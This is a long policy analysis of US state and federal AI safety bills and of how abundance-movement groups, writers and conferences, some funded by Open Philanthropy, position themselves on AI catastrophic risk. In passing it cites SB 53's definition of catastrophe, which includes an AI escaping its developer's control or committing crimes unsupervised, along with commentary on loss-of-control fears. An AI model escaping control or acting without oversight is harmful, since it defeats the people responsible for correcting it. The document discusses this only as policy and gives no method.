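California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious of the state bills. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut models down, assess their risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

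SB 53, the 2025 replacement, became law. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a safety report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who assess these risks when they report them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, because the AI helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaped its developer's control.

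Before passing SB 53, legislators weakened it to answer its opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold above the original $100 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law sets no standard for how safe a company has to be. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about the risks it covers.

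Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI risk, reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare document that describes its safety practices in general terms. The law's weakness makes it a good test of opinion, because a group that supports any binding AI safety law should have little trouble supporting this one, and a group that opposes it would probably oppose almost any other.

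New York's RAISE Act started out stronger than the version that became law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill that the legislature passed in 2025 required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025), its sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, hoped that New York and California together could create a national standard in practice. By the time RAISE became law, its reporting rules were substantially identical to California's, according to Bullock, though a New York agency got some power to write more detailed ones.

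### What Congress has tried

Preemption means a federal rule that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year version into a budget bill. Under the text quoted by Lawfare, a legal publication, no state could enforce any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." The provision contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. In November House leaders considered attaching a new version to the annual defense bill, according to a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. That also failed, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws.

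The order had done little by June 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, complained that the Commerce Department was late with its review of state laws, so the Federal Communications Commission could not start its part. The Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a policy statement. In April, the Justice Department did join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law.

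In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would face federal reporting requirements and regular outside audits. Bullock thinks this is the best federal framework proposed so far, but he opposes the draft because he expects courts to read its preemption clause as covering more than the handful of state safety laws that the federal rules would replace. He would call the draft a very reasonable compromise if the clause covered only those laws.

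Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a single national standard with duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. The announcement names no outside group as a supporter.

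Congress hasn't passed any of this. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September without reaching the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Because of these bills, whether a group supports preemption is a poor yes-or-no test. Someone who backs the FRONTIER Act wants to override state laws and also put binding duties on AI companies. Support for preemption counts against a group only when it would replace the state laws with nothing, or with only a promise.

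Pro-housing people are also comfortable with preemption, since they have spent years persuading states to override city zoning, as California's SB 79 does. Even SB 53 stops cities and counties from writing their own rules for the most advanced models.

### Chip controls and money for testing

The Commerce Department requires a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, so that Chinese developers have less computing power. Some supporters worry about catastrophe and others mainly want the United States to beat China, so a think tank's support for the controls doesn't show its motive. The controls restrict chip sellers more than AI developers. That changed briefly on June 12, 2026, when the government used its export powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone.

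Most public money for AI testing goes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), a federal office that checks models for dangerous abilities. The Great American AI Act would give it $100 million a year and the power to regulate auditors. A group could support such funding without wanting the law to impose any duty on companies. Funding for the office has usually been proposed in larger bills, so groups have rarely had to take a position on it alone, and none of the nine is well known for one.

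### Groups with Coefficient Giving money

#### California YIMBY and YIMBY Action

California's housing groups had an easy chance to help AI safety by supporting SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, also wrote SB 79 and many of the state's other housing laws. Coefficient Giving's leaders have since praised SB 53 by name, and signing on as a supporter takes almost no effort.

The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis lists 48 supporters and eight opponents of the bill as of September 9, 2025. The supporters include Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds for AI safety, as well as unions, children's advocates and the California Democratic Party. Two housing groups in the state, California YIMBY and YIMBY Action, are on neither list, though both are on good terms with the bill's author.

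California YIMBY had ordinary reasons to stay silent. It was trying to get SB 79 through the legislature that month and needed votes from legislators on both sides of the AI debate. The Bay Area Council, a business group that backed SB 79, had signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) a year earlier. Silence also avoids annoying any of California YIMBY's main donors, who probably disagree with one another about AI law.

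The New Republic reports that California YIMBY endorsed California Forever, a plan by Silicon Valley investors to build a new city between San Francisco and Sacramento, and that the endorsement confused a state senator. Unlike rules for training AI models, a planned city falls within a housing group's work.

#### The Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress has the largest innovation grants and an AI policy team, so its position would be the most informative. It isn't on either SB 53 list, but Washington think tanks seldom register on California bills, so its absence is much weaker evidence than California YIMBY's. Several free-market groups signed a January 2026 letter asking Congress to preempt state AI laws, but the Institute for Progress did not.

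The institute's best-known work on AI law concerns chips and power. In late 2025 it published an analysis in which it warned that selling Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China would shrink the American lead in computing power. Two of its staff, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, have also recommended "special compute zones," where data centers and the power plants that feed them would get permits faster. In *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, Frazier (2025) took up their idea and also blamed the patchwork of state AI laws for holding back startups.

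Neither position is favorable treatment of AI risk by the strict definition used here. The chip analysis comes closer, since limits on computing power slow the most capable Chinese systems, but it would also make sense to someone who cared only about military competition. Both positions also fit the mission the institute set for itself.

#### The Niskanen Center

The Niskanen Center has no known position on any of the bills. In *Niskanen's abundance-related policy work*, the center puts housing at the core of its agenda, followed by state capacity. The center has probably had no large direct support from Coefficient Giving since 2020, so its lack of a known position is little evidence for or against the funder's influence.

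The Niskanen Center's idea of abundance contains a possible argument for AI oversight. Its *Varieties of Abundance* (2025) says the movement's factions agree on two goals. They want to change rules to favor people who build over people who block, and they want the government to be able to manage complicated tasks again. The first goal makes AI safety rules look like one more set of permits, but the second is close to Bullock's case for a federal AI regulator. He argues that AI may soon become a serious security problem that only the federal government could handle. Since agencies take years to build up expertise, he wants Congress to start now. An abundance supporter could agree with him on state capacity grounds without any influence from Coefficient Giving.

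### Groups with other backers

#### Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress, the trade association that sponsored the 2025 abundance conference, is the clearest opponent of state safety laws among the nine. Its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) quotes the letter about SB 1047 that the group and seven other organizations sent the governor. The signers called the harms the bill was meant to prevent, such as mass casualties from biological weapons, "theoretical," and the damage to California's economy "all too real." Besides opposing the bill, they argued that the danger itself wasn't established. Newsom vetoed the bill but rejected that argument.

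The letter's signers also objected that the bill had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers, to a feasibility study. Abundance supporters might share this complaint.

Chamber of Progress then opposed SB 53, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The Senate Rules Committee's list from two days earlier doesn't include it. The Assembly staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments, so Chamber of Progress may have softened by then. Transformer reports in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that the industry's arguments changed between the two bills. In 2024 opponents, including Chamber of Progress, complained about legal liability and warned, misleadingly in Transformer's view, that developers could go to jail for what users did with their products. SB 53 had no such liability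 rules, so opponents needed other objections.

Chamber of Progress, whose funders include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, describes itself as center-left and says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. An abundance group funded by Coefficient Giving could say much the same about its funder. Even if both assurances are true, the funders may have chosen organizations whose views they already liked.

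#### The Abundance Institute

The Abundance Institute is a technology policy nonprofit with no known Coefficient Giving money. Its head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, told a House subcommittee that it works to create the culture and policies that new technologies need to thrive (Chilson 2025, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*). Of the nine groups, it has the most consistent record on AI law, and it has opposed state rules.

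Chilson signed an online open letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. The institute's policy director, Taylor Barkley, has argued that even imperfect federal preemption is far better than letting each state write its own rules. According to The New Republic, the institute also encouraged the White House to preempt state regulation by executive order, which is roughly what Trump then tried to do. The staff could have taken these positions without a donor's instruction, since people who join an institute devoted to helping new technologies thrive are likely to dislike having 50 sets of AI rules.

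#### Americans for Prosperity and the Cato Institute

Americans for Prosperity, the Koch political operation, is the first of 43 signers of its January 28 letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The others include the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute, NetChoice and many state free-market think tanks. They all asked Congress to temporarily block state AI laws while it works out a national framework. They argued that differing state rules raise prices, hurt small companies more than large ones, and weaken the country against foreign rivals.

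The signers said they didn't want to leave AI unregulated and pointed out that existing laws would still apply. But states would have to stop regulating AI before Congress acted, and the letter sets no end date for the block on state laws and no deadline for the federal framework. It doesn't mention AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, and by national security the signers mean keeping ahead of competitors. The letter is therefore much closer to the 2025 moratorium than to the Great American AI Act.

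Cato didn't sign. A libertarian think tank would normally dislike new duties on companies and limits on trade in chips, so we would expect it to oppose most of the measures on the list. Libertarians also tend to be uneasy about Washington overruling the states, which could explain why Cato didn't sign. Cato isn't on either SB 53 list, and its decision not to sign shouldn't count as support for state safety laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, Niskanen and Chamber of Progress didn't sign either, and Chamber of Progress almost certainly wasn't trying to protect state AI rules.

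### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation is the only one of the nine that took money specifically to work on AI safety, so we would look there first for any evidence that funding bought positions.

The Foundation for American Innovation is not known to have endorsed SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In 2025, after its final grant from Open Philanthropy, it sent the Trump administration its advice in *Developing an AI Action Plan*. On energy, the foundation asked the government to set up special compute zones on federal land for data center clusters of more than five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. It also wanted AI data centers and their power plants exempted from full environmental review, and thought the matter urgent enough to justify emergency powers.

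Dean Ball, who has since joined the foundation, had written several critiques of SB 1047 by 2024. That year, he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called for federal preemption of all state-level AI regulation, according to LawAI. In its commentary, LawAI treats Ball as one of the most honest critics of such laws, but replies that no law is perfect and that SB 1047 and RAISE are far better than the average AI bill. The foundation picked Ball when his opposition to state rules was already on record.

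The funding didn't lead the foundation to reliably support state safety laws. It may still have paid for useful work, since a right-leaning group can argue for AI safety in Washington without endorsing a bill written by a San Francisco Democrat. Open Philanthropy ended its support in 2024, so it had no renewal to offer in exchange for an endorsement of SB 53 a year later, if it wanted one.

### How well positions match the money

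| Group | Coefficient Giving money | California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| California YIMBY | Housing | Not listed on SB 53 | Did not sign the 2026 letter |
| YIMBY Action | Housing | Not listed on SB 53 | Did not sign |
| Institute for Progress | Innovation policy | Not listed on SB 53 | Did not sign |
| Niskanen Center | Immigration, until 2020 | Not listed on SB 53 | Did not sign |
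| Foundation for American Innovation | AI safety, until 2024 | Not listed on SB 53 | Did not sign; Ball argued for preemption before he joined |
| Abundance Institute | None known | Chilson signed against SB 1047; not listed on SB 53 | Supports |
| Chamber of Progress | None known | Opposed both | Did not sign |
| Americans for Prosperity | None known | Not listed on SB 53 | Supports |
| Cato Institute | None known | Not listed on SB 53 | Did not sign |

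The table leaves out New York's RAISE Act because none of the nine groups has a known position on it. California's legislative staff publish lists of each bill's supporters and opponents. New York has no real equivalent, so the lack of a known position there is weaker evidence that a group didn't take one.

The groups with shared money haven't supported safety laws more than the others have. None of the nine backed SB 53 in the official lists. However, three of the four groups without Coefficient Giving money have campaigned against state AI laws, while none of the four with housing, innovation or immigration money has a record of doing so. The Future of Life Institute, which is on Inclusive Abundance's list of the movement, did support SB 53, but it is an AI safety group.

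Excluding the Foundation for American Innovation, there are eight groups, which is too few to establish much. If funding had nothing to do with opposition, all three opponents would come from the four unfunded groups about one time in 14 (4 of the 56 ways to choose three groups from eight). If we count Niskanen as unfunded, because its direct money stopped in 2020, the chance rises to more than one in six (10 of 56). Both figures assume that the groups are otherwise interchangeable, and they aren't.

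The three opponents are a technology trade association, a nonprofit that promotes new technology and the Koch network's campaigning arm. Two of the four funded groups are housing campaigns with no reason to have an opinion on AI. We could predict nearly every entry in the table from what each organization does and which party it gets along with, and knowing its funding would hardly help.

The most useful comparison is probably between the Institute for Progress and the Abundance Institute, since both are part of the abundance movement and have AI policy staff. The Institute for Progress has had Open Philanthropy money since its first year and has worked for tight controls on chips. The Abundance Institute has no such money and has worked against state regulation. But Open Philanthropy could assess the Institute for Progress's founders before funding them, and a funder worried about AI would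 be unlikely to have chosen a group with Chilson's views. We would therefore expect the same difference between the two groups even if the money had changed nothing.

A housing group might also stay quiet about AI law because AI isn't its subject, or because it privately dislikes AI rules and doesn't want to annoy a funder that supports them. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a funded group that had criticized AI safety laws before its first grant and then stopped. The public record for these nine groups contains no such case.

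### The "Abundance Landscape" and data centers

Inclusive Abundance, the abundance movement's organizing group, names AI as one of five core policy areas in its "Abundance Landscape" report. The list omits public transit, which abundance writers often discuss, though the group promised to add it in 2026.

The report treats AI at least partly as a reason to build power plants. The New Republic quotes its energy chapter, where AI is one of the "opportunities" because the technology will need "a tremendous amount of energy" and AI and energy experts must work together to supply it. The article doesn't quote anything from the report about AI as a danger, but it is a hostile article about the industry's influence, and a passage on catastrophic risk wouldn't have helped its case. The AI chapter may therefore contain more than the article shows. Making AI a core area means only that the movement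 should care about it. A group could belong there for writing safety laws or for fighting them, and Inclusive Abundance's list contains both kinds.

Groups with and without Coefficient Giving money have argued for more electric power. Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, a grantee of the Abundance and Growth Fund, made a similar case in an article with Josh Smith of the Abundance Institute. Both kinds of group also support the special compute zones.

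Critics like The New Republic see this enthusiasm as a sign that the AI industry has captured the movement. John Arnold, one of the movement's biggest donors, joined Meta's board to advise on energy for data centers. Abundance groups attack the community meetings, air quality rules and lawsuits that people now use to stop data centers near their homes. The article's best point is that data centers are driving up land prices and making homes harder to build, which a movement that cared mainly about homes might be expected to oppose.

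Industry probably has some influence, and a trade association that sponsors a conference presumably expects something for its money. But groups that have always wanted faster permits for power lines, factories and apartments would be expected to want them for data centers too. It would be more surprising if an abundance group defended environmental lawsuits only when they blocked Meta.

Whether a town should allow a data center is also a different question from whether the company inside it should have to test its models. The first is about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution, while the second is about what an AI system could do, wherever its computers are. Someone can oppose a data center because of its diesel generators without considering AI-designed viruses.

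xAI shows how little the two have to do with each other. The New Republic describes how its data center in Memphis started running gas-fired power without going through the permitting process, polluting a neighborhood whose air was already bad. Bullock describes how the same company meets California's AI safety law with a document that says almost nothing. Stricter air permits would have helped the neighbors in Memphis and left the safety document as thin as before. A tougher SB 53 would have improved the document and done nothing about the smoke.

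## What abundance writers, magazines and conferences say about AI risk

A housing group can ignore AI law, but people who write about politics and technology for a living have found AI hard to avoid. Their work also has publication dates, so if a writer warned about AI catastrophe years before a shared funder paid for any of their work, we know the funding didn't cause the warning.

### Klein and Thompson

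Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* opens with an imagined morning in 2050. People work fewer hours and share AI's profits, since AI learned from everybody's knowledge. The New Republic points out that this widely shared wealth makes the rest of that future possible. Klein and Thompson describe how well things could go without addressing AI risk or explaining how anyone kept the AI under control.

The omission is odd because Klein had already written about the danger. His March 2023 *New York Times* column, "This Changes Everything," cited a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was a 10% chance that human failure to control advanced AI would cause extinction or something about as bad. Klein concluded that society had to adapt much faster or make an enforceable decision to slow AI down. By the strict definition, the column treats AI risk favorably.

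In early March 2025, two weeks before the book came out, Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Klein told listeners he expected extremely capable AI within a few years and thought the government was unprepared. That October he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Klein pushed back on parts of the argument but took it seriously enough to discuss it for an hour.

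Klein seems to have kept discussion of AI's dangers to his journalism and discussion of its benefits to the book. According to The New Republic, he wanted the book to repair relations between progressives and the technology world, and a chapter on runaway AI wouldn't have helped.

Thompson is more enthusiastic about AI. The New Republic calls him a fan of AI who wants to win over skeptics, but notes that he has also written about its downsides. In April 2025, he asked in *The Atlantic* whether AI was making it harder for new graduates to find work. Graduate unemployment is a real worry but not a catastrophe in the sense used here, and he isn't known for backing binding safety rules. He and his co-author don't appear to share a view on AI risk.

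### Which came first, the view or the funder

#### Kelsey Piper

Piper is the clearest example of a writer who warned about AI risk before Open Philanthropy invested in her magazine. "The Case for Taking AI Seriously as a Threat to Humanity," which she published in Vox in December 2018, explained why a capable system with a badly chosen goal could do enormous harm. In 2024 she reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. She joined The Argument, an online magazine, when it launched in August 2025 with Open Philanthropy among its investors.

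The Rockefeller Foundation had paid to launch Future Perfect, the Vox section where Piper worked. But she came out of the effective altruism movement, which had been discussing AI risk for years and in which Open Philanthropy was already the biggest donor. She may have got her ideas from the same place as Open Philanthropy's staff.

#### Matthew Yglesias

In 2022, before The Argument existed, Yglesias also defended comparing AI risk to the *Terminator* films in his newsletter, *Slow Boring*. He thought Skynet, the military AI that turns on its makers, was a good introduction to the problem of controlling AI, though he considered the killer robots irrelevant.

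He has an older and looser link to the funder. In 2020 he became a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, which received its last Open Philanthropy grant that year. The grant was for immigration research, and it is hard to see how it could have led him to write about AI risk. Almost every writer on Washington policy has a similar link.

#### Ezra Klein

Klein's case is unclear. In October 2021 he interviewed Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, who was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. Open Philanthropy's *In the News* lists the episode under global catastrophic risks. The interview came 17 months before Klein's column, so a leader of the shared funder had made the case to Klein before Klein made a similar one to his readers.

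Other people could have persuaded Klein earlier, though. He co-founded Vox, which published Piper's article in 2018, and he wrote in his 2023 column that he had regularly spent time with people working on AI since moving to the Bay Area in 2018. He isn't known to have taken money from Moskovitz, Tuna or Coefficient Giving. An interview may have influenced him, but journalists are supposed to interview people with interesting arguments, and an interview isn't funding.

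#### Jerusalem Demsas

Demsas, who founded and edits *The Argument*, made her name writing about housing at Vox and then *The Atlantic*. AI catastrophe has not been one of her main subjects. Her most important decision on AI was probably to hire Piper, whose views were well known. Hiring Piper would have been a good way to please an investor worried about AI, but Piper would also have been an obvious choice for any new magazine that wanted an AI reporter.

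#### Jason Crawford and Tyler Cowen

In 2021 Jason Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, asked readers of the EA Forum to help him find the real disagreement between the progress studies movement and people worried about human extinction. He compared humanity to passengers in a car. Both sides wanted to reach the destination, but those worried about extinction thought the car was out of control and needed better steering, while the progress movement thought it was slowing down and needed more speed.

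A year later Crawford argued that safety is part of progress, an argument Berger and Oehlsen have since borrowed, and added that people have to work for it deliberately. On this view someone can want more technology and also want researchers to solve the problem of controlling AI. It leaves open whether governments should impose duties on AI companies. On the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, he described the future he hopes for as a "protopia," a world that keeps getting a little better but never reaches perfection, with AI as one of the technologies that could transform it.

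In March 2023, Cowen argued on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that nobody can predict the effects of a technology as important as AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He considered extinction possible, but saw no good way to single it out from countless other distant outcomes. He therefore thought the United States should go ahead with AI, partly because China might otherwise develop it first. He didn't object to safety work, but he has repeatedly asked those who predict doom to put their arguments into a formal model that others can test.

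Cowen and Crawford differ mostly on whether anyone knows enough to act. On Crawford's view, researchers can identify and reduce particular dangers, whereas on Cowen's, a law aimed at a particular danger will probably target the wrong one. Cowen's Emergent Ventures has supported some of the same projects as Open Philanthropy, but the two funders view AI differently.

It is hard to establish whether Crawford formed his position on AI risk before or after Open Philanthropy funded his work. Open Philanthropy supported Roots of Progress in its early days, around the time he was working out that position, and his 2021 post shows that he already knew the arguments but was not yet convinced.

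| Writer | On AI catastrophe | Earliest known link to Open Philanthropy | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelsey Piper | Warned of it in 2018 | Its investment in The Argument, 2025 | The view |
| Matthew Yglesias | Took it seriously in 2022 | The Niskanen Center, 2020; The Argument, 2025 | The view, unless Niskanen counts |
| Ezra Klein | Warned of it in 2023 | Interviewed its co-chief executive, 2021; no known money | Unclear |
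| Jason Crawford | Weighed it against slower progress in 2021 | Early support for Roots of Progress | Unclear |
| Tyler Cowen | Argued in 2023 for going ahead anyway | No known money, but some of the same grantees | Not applicable |
| Derek Thompson | Not a main theme | The Argument, 2025 | Not applicable |
| Jerusalem Demsas | Not a main theme | The Argument, 2025 | Not applicable |

The comparison leaves out Marc Andreessen, who uses the word "abundance" and rejects worry about AI risk altogether. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 has a section on abundance and lists "existential risk" among the ideas he regards as enemies. The New Republic counts him as part of the abundance movement's history and notes that Klein built one of his early columns on another Andreessen essay. Andreessen has no known tie to Coefficient Giving, and he has a large financial interest in AI through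 his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

### Vox and the people who moved

Klein and Yglesias co-founded Vox, where Demsas, Piper and Dylan Matthews also worked. That shared history probably explains these writers' shared views better than a shared funder does, because they worked together years before the Abundance and Growth Fund or The Argument existed. Thompson, the only well-known abundance writer in the group who didn't come from Vox, also worries least in print about catastrophe. The pattern rests on very few people, and Demsas doesn't fit it particularly well.

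Matthews is the best-known person to have gone from this group to the funder, but money alone doesn't easily explain his history. In 2015 he wrote a Vox article about an effective altruism conference at Google, complaining that worry about AI was crowding out the fight against global poverty. Three years later he started Future Perfect, which published Piper's warning within months, so by then he was evidently willing to give the argument space. He joined Coefficient Giving's abundance team much later, to work on other subjects.

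Open Philanthropy's staff also write for outside publications, and its November 2025 newsletter listed their work (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Deena Mousa, a researcher, explained in *Works in Progress*, a magazine owned by Stripe, why AI hasn't replaced radiologists. Another researcher wrote about ancient economies for *Asterisk*, a magazine popular with effective altruists. Jacob Trefethen, who runs a health program, published two essays on what AI can and can't do for medical research.

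None of these articles was about catastrophe. They are closer to what an informed, moderately skeptical economist might write. Mousa's article in *Works in Progress*, for example, explained that AI changes some jobs more slowly than people expect. It therefore seems unlikely that the funder was trying to frighten the progress movement about AI.

AI companies recruit from the same circle. Santi Ruiz spoke at the 2025 Progress Conference as a member of the Institute for Progress, where he ran the interview series *Statecraft*. The speaker list in the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* gives his employer as Anthropic. Anthropic's staff and the movement's writers already know one another, before any of the expected Anthropic donations have reached abundance groups.

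### The Argument

The Argument raised about $4 million at a $20 million valuation, according to *The left gets a new publication* (Tani, 2025). The investors were Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Patrick Collison and five other people, including Rachel Pritzker and Twilio co-founder John Wolthuis. Emergent Ventures added a grant. Together the eight investors bought about 17% of the company, or 20% if the valuation includes the new money. That would average a little over 2% each, though nobody has published the actual shares.

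An investor in a magazine can't threaten to withhold next year's grant, as a think tank's grantmaker can, but the magazine may need to raise more money later. Subscriptions reduce that need. The Argument sells them with a promise of at least five articles a week, and a magazine that can live on subscriptions has less reason to worry about its backers than a nonprofit with one large donor.

Open Philanthropy filed the investment under its abundance program. The stated purpose was journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth," with no mention of AI.

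#### What it publishes about AI

The Argument lists AI governance among its subjects, alongside housing, energy and immigration. The magazine also plans to publish articles on how new technologies affect fields such as health care and education. Piper covers AI, according to the magazine's *The Team* page, and Thompson and Yglesias are columnists. Occasional contributors include Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress.

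The New Republic calls the magazine "frequently techno-optimist" but concedes that it has published several good articles on the more wasteful side of Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for AI. The concession carries more weight than the complaint because it comes from a critic. But an article about wasteful AI spending suggests that AI companies have promised too much, which is a different point from warning that they may build AI too powerful for people to control.

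The same magazine publishes enthusiasm for AI, doubts about the AI business and serious worry about catastrophe. Its writers held most of these views before they wrote for it. Piper has been consistent on AI risk since 2018, and Thompson was an optimist before he had a column there.

#### Independence from investors

The Argument doesn't appear to have published rules on editorial independence. Demsas told Tani that the magazine would have no "formal relationship" with the abundance movement, though she called abundance liberalism a central part of one of its main subjects. *Revolving Door Project Executive Director On New Abundance Publication* (Hauser, 2025) quotes a May 2025 invitation to prospective funders that called The Argument a "pro-abundance magazine." Both descriptions can be true, but the invitation describes more directly what funders would be paying for.

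In her launch post for The Argument, Demsas promised to publish socialists, libertarians and center-right conservatives as well as liberals, and said she wouldn't agree with all of them. To guard against the staff's own leanings, a committee of people with different politics checks the magazine's poll questions for bias before the polls go out. The committee has no say over articles about an investor or an investor's causes.

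The Argument discloses some conflicts of interest. *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025), its report on the Abundance 2025 conference, discloses in a footnote that the writer was an invited speaker. Where it mentions John Arnold moderating a panel, another footnote discloses that Arnold Ventures is an investor in the magazine. Neither footnote mentions Open Philanthropy, which also invested in the magazine and, according to The New Republic, sponsored the conference. The article doesn't discuss Open Philanthropy, so the omission may be ordinary practice, but the footnotes name only one of the two funders with money in both the magazine and the conference.

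The Nation (2025) attacked the magazine in its first week for depending on some of the richest people in the country. The criticism is reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the magazine will publish about AI, because no single position on SB 53 would please Arnold, Collison and Moskovitz.

### The Abundance conferences

When the Foundation for American Innovation announced the Abundance 2025 conference, it listed infrastructure, science, housing, state capacity, energy and immigration as topics. AI wasn't on the list, but on the schedule that The New Republic examined, it got as much time as housing and less than energy. There is no known session on AI safety, and the featured speakers on AI were more likely to talk about building data centers or staying ahead of China.

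Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute helped organize the 2024 and 2025 abundance conferences. The second had 15 cohosts, nine sponsors and over 600 people by his count. His speech there didn't mention the danger of AI (Trembath 2025). He listed effective altruism among the traditions that had fed into the movement, and AI researchers among the people he hoped the idea could unite. Most of the speech defended the movement against the charge that donors had manufactured it.

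The sponsors included both Chamber of Progress and Open Philanthropy, so money came from both sides of the AI argument. If either side was paying for a particular position on AI risk, the industry seems to have got more for its money. But Nvidia and the Foundation for American Innovation had other reasons to be there, and people who care about permits would naturally discuss energy for data centers.

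Corridor conversations seem to have been about topics other than AI risk. The Argument's reporter heard people talking excitedly about housing finance, administrative law and nuclear power. One speaker told the reporter that people had accosted him in the halls for preferring supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars to high-speed rail. An article of that length would probably have mentioned arguments about AI risk if there had been any.

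Marshall Kosloff, the conference's master of ceremonies and the host of a podcast about abundance, wanted "nothing to do with" an abundance line on AI, but he wasn't speaking for the cohosts. One of his podcast guests, Austin Ahlman of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told him that this position was "nowhere close to where the status quo is." Ahlman thought Silicon Valley saw abundance as an easy way to get the rules it needed for a rapid AI build-out.

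Kosloff and Ahlman could both be right, because Kosloff was describing what he wanted the movement to say and Ahlman was describing who turned up and why. A movement without an agreed position on AI leaves the subject to the members and sponsors who care about it most. In September 2025, those were mostly people who wanted to build more AI.

### The Progress Conferences

Roots of Progress holds its conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue whose owners also run LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. The first conference, in October 2024, had about 200 guests. Scott Alexander, who has blogged about AI risk for many years, described it in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* on Astral Codex Ten.

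Most of the people Alexander talked to were worried about AI safety, though he had expected them to want AI as fast as possible. They understood how AI that improves itself could run out of control, but they still supported AI, "awkwardly," out of what he called a generic loyalty to progress. He joked that if they heard AI might threaten humanity within ten years, they would fight to shorten that to five, and he admitted to a little of the same impulse. He also warned that the people he talked to might not be representative.

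His observation separates what people believe from what they campaign for. If he is right, much of this movement already accepted in 2024 that AI was dangerous. A funder would not have needed to persuade them of that, but would have struggled more to get them to back rules that might slow a technology down.

The second conference, in October 2025, had more than 350 guests, and one of its four tracks was "AI Protopia: How AI can improve the world," according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025*. Cowen interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI in a keynote session. The speakers included two people from OpenAI, one from Google DeepMind, two from Andreessen Horowitz and five from the Institute for Progress, as well as Berger, Thompson and Demsas.

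The Roots of Progress Institute's *AI Protopia* collects seven recordings from the track. Altman and Cowen discussed the next GPT model and how AI would affect profit margins in food, health care and housing. Other sessions covered free speech law, AI in government, AI for science, fact-checking on social media, and how to start a leading AI company. Emmett Shear, whose company works on AI alignment, talked about societies strangling themselves with complex systems. The talk descriptions don't mention AI catastrophe, although people probably discussed it in the sessions that guests organized.

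#### Who paid

The Roots of Progress Institute's *Announcing Progress Conference 2025* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 AI pause letter, among the early sponsors. Ben Thomas, the event manager, later welcomed seven more, including Halcyon Ventures, which invests in AI safety and security companies. At least three sponsors were seriously worried about AI, so it is surprising that the conference put Altman on stage and included a talk on founding an AI lab.

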